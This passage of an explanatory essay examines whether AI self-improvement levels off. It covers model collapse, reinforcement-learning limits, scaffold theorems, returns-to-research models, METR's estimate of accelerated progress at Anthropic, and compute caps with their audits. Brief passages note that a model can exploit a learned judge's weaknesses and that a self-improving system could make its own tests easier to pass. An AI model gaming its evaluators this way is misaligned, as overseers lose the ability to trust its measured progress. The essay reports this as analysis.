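An earlier version of Zenil's paper made the much stronger claim that any system that improves itself with less and less outside help must collapse. The proof assumed that each model learns only to match the distribution of its training data, that it sees a finite sample, and that the share of training signal from outside the system shrinks to zero. Zenil argued that an intelligence explosion would meet the last condition because it involves systems that need ever less human input. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) brought the claim to a wider audience under a title that omits these conditions.

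The later version of the paper drops most of this. It works through a case in which each model is a mixture of its predecessor and a fixed outside source, with the source making up a share α of the mixture. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α.

- If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of what it was at the start. It falls to 1% after 99 rounds and keeps falling, although the outside share is shrinking to zero.
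- If α is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the outside share shrinks faster, and half of the original error remains for ever.

The outcome in this case depends on how much correction the system receives in total. Zenil also now distinguishes autonomy from isolation. A system that designs experiments and learns from the results may need no human text, but it still gets correction from the outside world.

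A narrower result survives. If a model with distribution Q trains a successor R purely to imitate it, the successor's expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the unavoidable uncertainty in Q's own output and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. The successor can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when R equals Q. A perfect student of this kind is a copy of its teacher. Any improvement has to come from something else in the loop, such as a rule for choosing which outputs to keep.

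Zenil tested this with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A program saw eight digits, then updated its guess about the rule over 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions to the evidence, it predicted only 53.8% of later digits correctly, which is close to guessing. When it received the true value of one randomly chosen digit per round, it reached 99%, and when it could choose the digit, it reached 100%. In all three cases its guess perfectly fitted the evidence it had accepted, so that fit didn't show which version was improving. The test's design favours outside checking, because the "verifier" revealed correct digits instead of only marking guesses right or wrong. The test also used small programs instead of language models.

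A loop without new information can still improve, because a system may hold information that it has not yet worked out. Processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not contain, but it can make more of that information usable. If a ball is in one of 1,024 boxes, the boxes fix its position completely, which is 10 bits of information, but someone who has opened half of them has learned only 5.5 bits on average. In another of Zenil's tests, the evidence stayed at 16 digits while a search considered longer and longer candidate programs. The best version predicted 75% of later digits, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same evidence. The search had an advantage, because its list of candidates included the right rule. Still, the result shows that extra computation can produce gains from fixed evidence until everything useful has been worked out.

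### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning with a verifier avoids the problem of a model grading itself. Its gains might still level off if training can only make the model more likely to produce answers the base model could already write.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this limit in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version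 when each had 128 attempts. They concluded that training made good lines of reasoning more likely without creating new ones, and that it made some rare ones disappear.

With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a valid argument. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

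The finding is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it may look, because training could greatly improve a model's everyday performance just by making it reliable at problems the base model can sometimes solve. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can pick out the right attempt. In the voting example, the model solved 97 questions at least once in ten attempts but averaged only 55 per attempt.

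Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training tends to stay inside the boundary. A common algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though such problems are the ones it could learn the most from.

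Their remedy uses a small amount of help. They first let the model try each problem 256 times to find where its ability ends. They then picked 20 problems near that boundary, had a teacher write out solutions, trained the model briefly on these, and went back to reinforcement learning. They repeated the whole procedure three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, plain reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points, and the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8. The averages hide large differences between models, as the pass@256 scores on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, show:

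| Model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | With teacher guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

Plain reinforcement learning made Llama considerably worse at this measure but made Qwen3-8B better, and it raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7. So the boundary that Yue and colleagues found is common in this kind of training but not inevitable. Teacher guidance can also make models worse at some problems. Before training, the five models failed on 538 problems in total. Afterwards, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they could solve before, which left 350 unsolved.

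Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can expand the set of problems a model can solve. But the stronger model is a source of outside information, and a laboratory with the world's strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. Two other lines of work try to expand the set without such a teacher. In one, 2025 research on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), cited by Cai and colleagues, found that longer and carefully controlled training can expand it. This is plausible because problems share methods. A technique the model uses once in a hundred attempts on an easier problem may become routine after long training, and the model may then apply it to a problem it had always failed.

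In Absolute Zero, one model both sets and solves programming tasks during training. Tasks that the model always solves or always fails give no training signal, so training favors tasks near the limit of its ability. As the model improves, the tasks can get harder. This loop needs no teacher, and the self-play loop built by Cowsik and colleagues needs no base model either. How much self-play helps with tasks outside the training games depends on how well the learned skills transfer.

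None of these experiments on the boundary used a frontier model. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights, and Cai and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion. A larger model can solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reinforce.

### Frozen weights and a changing scaffold

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds, and benchmarks provide an outside check on the results. If a line of edits stops improving results, the search can return to an earlier agent. But the underlying models stay frozen, so it is unclear how much the agents can improve through better tools alone.

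Bobadilla-Suarez published a theorem about this in September 2026. Let V be a quality score between 0 and 1, V₀ the score at the start, and B the highest score that any reachable draft can have. If every round of revision improves the expected score, the gains from all rounds together satisfy

gain 1 + gain 2 + gain 3 + … ≤ B − V₀

Suppose an agent starts at 0.40 and cannot go above a limit B of 0.90. Its gains add up to at most 0.50, so at most ten rounds can bring a gain of 0.05 or more, and later gains must shrink towards zero. Gains can stay above a fixed size indefinitely only if B keeps rising.

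B can rise for a while with frozen weights. Bobadilla-Suarez gives the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and saves it for later rounds. The agent can then check code changes it couldn't check before, so the same model can produce better drafts. The theorem assumes that there is still a final limit, V*(W), on what a model with weights W can achieve in any scaffold it could build. Under this assumption, improvement ends at or below V*(W), and going higher requires new weights or a new architecture.

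Adding agents does not raise this limit if the system picks the best answer, since a single agent could have reached that answer. A majority vote can beat every individual agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez compared 30 agent runs that used two of Anthropic's Claude models, and more than half of the runs failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

The proof is short, and the result depends mostly on its assumptions. Nobody knows V*(W) for any real model, so a developer cannot use the theorem to predict whether improvement will end just above today's level or far beyond it. Any process also levels off if the score cannot exceed 1, but an agent that solves every task on a benchmark may still be getting better at harder work. Bobadilla-Suarez accepts that an open-ended goal might have no maximum score. Freezing the weights also does not cap a coding agent with access to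 enough chips, because it could write a program that trains a successor.

The evidence is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it. In the same study, Claude Sonnet revised its solutions to 55 real software problems, and its average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. For the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. The loop stopped working on a task once it passed, so the later averages count finished tasks as zeros. In 9,395 work sessions by human programmers from before AI coding tools, the amount of code changed also fell from one edit to the next. This suggests that some of the decline comes from how people and machines finish a piece of work.

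Bobadilla-Suarez also cites a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process. The process worked better than the procedures they compared it with when the model was strong, and worse when the model was moderately strong. If that pattern holds, a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine could level off with one model and start improving again as soon as its developers gave it a better model.

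### What a verifier adds

A verifier selects answers using a check that is independent of the model's own assessment. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model was, and a timer shows whether a rewritten program runs faster. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them. A checking program gives the same answer the same score every time and needs very little computation, while a judge trained on human preferences only approximates what people want, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

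Zenil makes the same distinction in reply to people who cite game-playing systems against the theory. A program that learns Go by playing itself generates nearly all its own data, but the rules of the game determine who won, so the loop is open to correction. So is the loop of a system that writes its own conjectures and proofs and sends them to a proof checker. A proof checker can only show which conclusions follow from given axioms, but a real experiment can also supply facts that reasoning alone could not.

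The plateau that Song and colleagues found therefore applies to closed loops, in which the model both writes the answers and judges them. A loop with a verifier can still stall, for instance when every attempt at a problem fails. But a developer can often restart it with easier problems, a few worked solutions or a better base model.

How much a verifier helps depends on what it can check. Learning to play Go perfectly does not make a system good at chemistry. Many kinds of work have no quick automatic test, and *What Broke & Why* gives open-ended helpfulness as an example. In research, a program can check whether an experiment ran correctly, but Chen and colleagues point out that someone must first choose what is worth testing, and no verifier in their ranking does that. Whether research as a whole brings smaller returns over time is a separate question.

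A system that improves across many fields may need to improve its evaluators too, and it could then make its own tests easier to pass. Using a second model as judge helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Zenil compared how 26 language models departed from a mathematical ideal when predicting simple sequences. These departures were more similar within a family of models (correlation 0.47) than between families (0.29). Zenil calls this finding exploratory, and the task was far from ordinary grading. Still, it is a reason to prefer a judge from a different family or, better, a test that involves no model.

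Verifiers are the main difficulty for a developer who wants to use the plateau as a ceiling. The developer would have to keep every useful verifier out of the self-training loop for as long as the system existed. But a coding agent needs a compiler and tests to do its ordinary work, and both can also grade its training data.

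## Whether automated AI research levels off by itself

A laboratory that automates its research can check the work with compilers, experiments and benchmarks, so it largely avoids the problem of a model grading its own answers. Progress could still slow because new ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI might supply that effort, since better AI means more and better researchers. If it can't supply enough, progress will slow, but it won't necessarily stop.

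### A model of returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI did all the research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Progress would then come only from software, which includes training methods, model designs, data and scaffolds. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either by running twice as many copies of a model or by running a better model.

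Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. One doubling of software then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The AI workforce is also twice as productive by then, so the time needed is multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days.

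| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Doublings completed by day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 4 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 6 |
| 1.3 | 0.85 times | 30, 26, 22, 19, 16 | 26 |

When r is 1, software improves exponentially. When r is 1.3, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and under the formula infinitely many doublings occur before day 203. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion. They call the case where r is below 1 a fizzle, but with r = 0.7, software still improves 32-fold in the first ten months and more than 4,000-fold in ten years. A constant r below 1 therefore slows progress but sets no upper limit on it, and software levels off only if r falls to zero.

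The model assumes that r stays constant, that every improvement immediately speeds up the next, and that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher in ten months. Eth and Davidson accept that the last assumption is unrealistic, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this would bring both the fast and the slow cases closer to exponential growth.

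### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then at the research group Epoch AI, did this for computer vision. They measured software by the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard, and effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson report the resulting central estimate as 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same group's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

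Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They raise the vision estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. These adjustments are judgments, and they account for most of the range. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models whose ranges fall on both sides of 1. They also warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect, since a count of authors, for example, treats every author as equally productive.

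Cunningham and colleagues used newer figures for the companies that build the largest models. They took algorithmic efficiency to be tripling every year, along with research staff and the compute used for experiments. This gives

r = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1

The result is exactly on the threshold, so small changes to the inputs would move it to either side. If efficiency is improving tenfold a year, as one cited estimate has it, r would be about 2.1. If efficiency is only tripling each year while AI agents have made total research effort grow tenfold a year, r is about 0.5.

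Because AI does not yet do all the research, Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model speeds up the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. With r = 1, progress would therefore keep speeding up without more chips or staff if each point made research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

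Their rough estimate of the current figure is 9%. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's Claude models then gained 16 points, and its staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising. An average of 9% is consistent with such a rise, since 3% per point for the first eight points and 15% for the next eight would give nearly the same total. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the latest models have reached the threshold.

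### Whether the research runs short of chips

All these estimates come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips. AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. With a fixed number of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

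Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Eth and Davidson acknowledge, though, that as the best models improve, experiments on small ones may become less informative, and useful experiments may have to get larger too.

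The dispute is partly about how well research labour can substitute for compute. In one simple formula, research speed is 2CL / (C + L), where C is compute and L is labour. With C fixed at 1, increasing labour from 1 to 10 raises the speed from 1 to 1.8, and increasing it to 100 raises the speed to 1.98. No amount of labour brings it to 2. If speed were instead the square root of C × L, a hundred times as much labour would make research ten times as fast.

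In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a standard production function to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, to see which kind of formula fits real laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

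Even in the first formula, the shortage of chips limits only the speed of research, which continues at up to twice its original rate, so total effort keeps growing. If r is 1, software keeps doubling, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A laboratory can speed up progress again by buying more chips.

Compute would set a level if better algorithms helped only when developers had enough chips to use them. Gundlach and co-authors, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been worth about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version:

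capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but further improvements to A add nothing. Doubling the chips raises the maximum to 40,000. This is a plateau, but its level depends on how many chips the developer has, and developers keep buying more. Whether governments could hold compute down deliberately is a separate question.

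### Bottlenecks within the research process

AI can already help more with some parts of model development than with others. Suppose that training a model takes two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI reduces the cost of that step to zero, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends when the improved step accounts for little of the total cost, and can resume when AI learns to improve the other step. The researchers expect larger gains in work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, than in designing new architectures.

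Some components also have fixed limits. If a program runs a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, research can at most double how efficiently the program uses that chip. We can't infer the whole system's limit from the limit on one component, because researchers can replace the component or find a method that does not need it.

Fixed hardware does impose a final limit, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of these must be the best. Eth and Davidson therefore expect r to fall to zero eventually, but they see no reason for this to happen just above the level of human researchers. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing into a productive adult. Developers were using nearly 10²⁶ to train the largest models in early 2025, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. Comparing a brain with a chip is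 very rough, so this supports only the general point that the limit could be far away.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. If they are right, research might well level off, but only after a very large increase in capability.

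### When unlimited growth can be ruled out

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for measurements that would rule out infinite capability in a finite time. Let I be capability, and suppose its rate of increase is

dI/dt = a × I^p

If p is above 1 and a stays constant, I becomes infinite in a finite time. Starting from I = 1, with a = 0.5 per year and p = 1.5, this takes 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years. If p is at most 1 and a stays below some fixed number, I remains finite at all times. A developer can estimate p by plotting the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope.

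Jafari and colleagues also derive limits from power, cooling and data bandwidth. If these limits restricted a system to gaining 10 points a year, its capability could not become infinite in finite time, but it could still gain 100 points in ten years and 1,000 in a hundred. Similarly, a value of p at or below 1 rules out infinite capability in finite time but does not set a ceiling. With p = 1, capability grows exponentially and eventually passes any fixed level.

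The result also depends on how people measure capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. This means p is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale. Jafari and colleagues fix a scale based on errors in a chosen set of benchmarks, but their test then applies to that scale and may not hold for other measures.

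Ord gives another reason to doubt infinite growth. A model has to finish training before it can help build its successor, so each generation takes time. If that time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into a year, and capability cannot become infinite within the year however much each generation adds. The r = 1.3 example has infinitely many doublings before day 203 because it treats improvement as continuous.

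A minimum time per generation still allows enormous growth. Suppose each generation takes three months and increases capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million by the end of the year. Ord expects that some limit would eventually turn growth into an S-shaped curve, but this argument does not establish where it would level off.

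### How testing time limits the value of intelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that improve by choosing and testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing what to test, but every test takes the same time for all agents. Let β be the chance that an agent picks the best available hypothesis directly. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share q of the hypotheses are useful. Its chance of success on each test is then

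β + (1 − β) × q

If only 1% of hypotheses are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 90.1% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 10.9% of the time. The first makes progress about 8.3 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the speed advantage approaches 9, the ratio of the two values of β, and never exceeds it.

Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence (β). The agent with β = 0.9 finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the one with β = 0.1. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as in digital work, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as in physical experiments. Requiring authorisation for some steps reduced the speed advantage in the digital case from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8.

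The limit on intelligence is partly built into the simulation, since β cannot exceed 1 and a clever agent cannot invent a faster test. AI research is also mostly digital, and better software can shorten the experiments. Luuk agrees that these bottlenecks are weaker in digital work. Slow tests delay the agents in the simulation, but they can still complete every available improvement, so testing time again affects how fast they improve but not the level they reach.

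### What laboratories measure now

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

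Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

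METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The measurements also concern well-specified tasks, which may be easier to speed up than open-ended research. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that automated research has already begun to level off at Anthropic.

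A doubling of the rate of progress does not show that r is above 1. If AI assistance makes research twice as fast and then stops improving, progress continues at the new rate. The acceleration can sustain itself only if each new generation of AI speeds up research enough.

Laboratories also publish figures on how much of the work AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, up from under 1% in February. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July figure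 from OpenAI showing that the share of its research compute spent running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures describe how much work AI does, and it is harder to tell from them how much faster research is progressing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 post in which the company said it had not reached recursive self-improvement, reported that staff were adding about eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The share of research that Claude leads also cannot rise above 100%. Once AI does nearly all the research, further acceleration depends on more and better AI researchers, which is the situation the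 r model describes.

### The sceptics and the replies

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in coding bring much smaller gains in research, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures give a smaller gap. Their threshold of 15% is about 1.7 times their estimate of 9%, but they think the estimate is too high, so the true gap could be much wider.

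Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is the best response so far, though a doubling at one company is not runaway acceleration. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, so the argument is against a sudden explosion. Most of it concerns how much progress a given amount of effort will produce.

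In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to their own development but expects friction to use up much of the gain. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a test score, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Thousands of similar agents also tend to try similar things, and a few people with good judgment still have to direct them. Company leaders also have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

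Lambert illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share s of a job can be divided among n workers, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/n)

If 90% of research can be divided in this way, ten agents make it 5.3 times as fast and a thousand agents 9.9 times. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. This is a limit on speed, and it applies only while the divisible share stays at 90%. If agents learned to do half of the remaining work in parallel, the maximum would rise to twenty times.

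How far s can rise depends on whether AI can acquire the judgment that Lambert thinks it lacks. Anthropic has tested this by comparing Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Lambert doubts that models can find a new approach to AI, which is harder to test than choosing the next step in a project.

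In a July note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fade. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lorica reports that by November METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the recent trend will continue, which Naam and Lambert dispute.

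Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, but thinks models could still become able to replace most remote workers. Linear progress would give people more time to prepare for a dangerous level of capability, but AI would still reach it.

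## Limits on compute

Chips are much easier to track than ideas. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies make. A government can limit how much computation goes into the next model even if it cannot predict how capable that model will be.

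A limit on compute could be a threshold on training compute that triggers legal duties, a hard cap on the compute of any one model, or a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable.

### Thresholds, hard caps and shares

Two laws already impose duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, but neither caps that compute. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to assess the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual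 revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under either law, a developer that fulfils its duties may train a model with 10²⁸ operations or more.

A hard cap does forbid larger models. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it, enforced by law and by security features in the chips. The cap on running covers a gap left by the training cap, since a model can also do better by computing for longer while it answers.

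Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set their cap a thousand times lower. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴, already exceed the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones above the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and a cap set too high could be disastrous. They want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades, so it is a gate with a very demanding condition.

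The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Assuming 40% of that speed in a real training run, an unmonitored group with 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where approval is first required, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

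The third device limits how companies use their compute rather than the size of their models. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so a company that labeled capability research as safety research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

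### The 15% cap on capability research

In November two members of the group proposed a simpler version, under which a company could use at most 15% of its compute for capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research with little effect on capability. Most of the rest runs classifiers that detect misuse or sits idle. Under the cap, the company would have to move about half of its total compute to other uses.

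They describe how outsiders could check this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. For a research job, the log also shows which AI agents and further jobs it started.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capability counts towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, the generation of training data, training itself, and the agents that do this work.
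3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of projects, for example 30, that it classed as something other than capability research.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor has to confirm both that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that the company has no hidden ones. Lifland argues that almost every limit on AI development depends on both checks, including limits not stated in terms of compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on hidden chips.

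In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to get around the audit. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. They also admit that capability research is hard to define precisely. To discourage false reports, they would first put the disclosures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with real liability.

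Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate depends on that start date, on companies keeping to the cap, and on how strongly research responds to compute, which is disputed. For the August proposal, the group used its own model of AI progress with the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. It assumed that the limits would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering, and that the safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability would.

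The authors published quickly, are "not very confident in any given detail", and think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement. In August the group had also conceded that a constant share gains most of its time at fairly low levels of capability, when extra time is worth less. But the cap does slow research immediately, which is one reason *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates it as similar to or slightly better than a waiting period before new models may do AI research.

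A percentage cap also loosens as a company grows. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every year, research compute returns to its old level after about 25 months and keeps rising. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research, which would not rise when the company bought more chips. Either kind of cap leaves the company with chips it could switch back to capability research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, acknowledge that this could cause a spike in progress if the limit ended.

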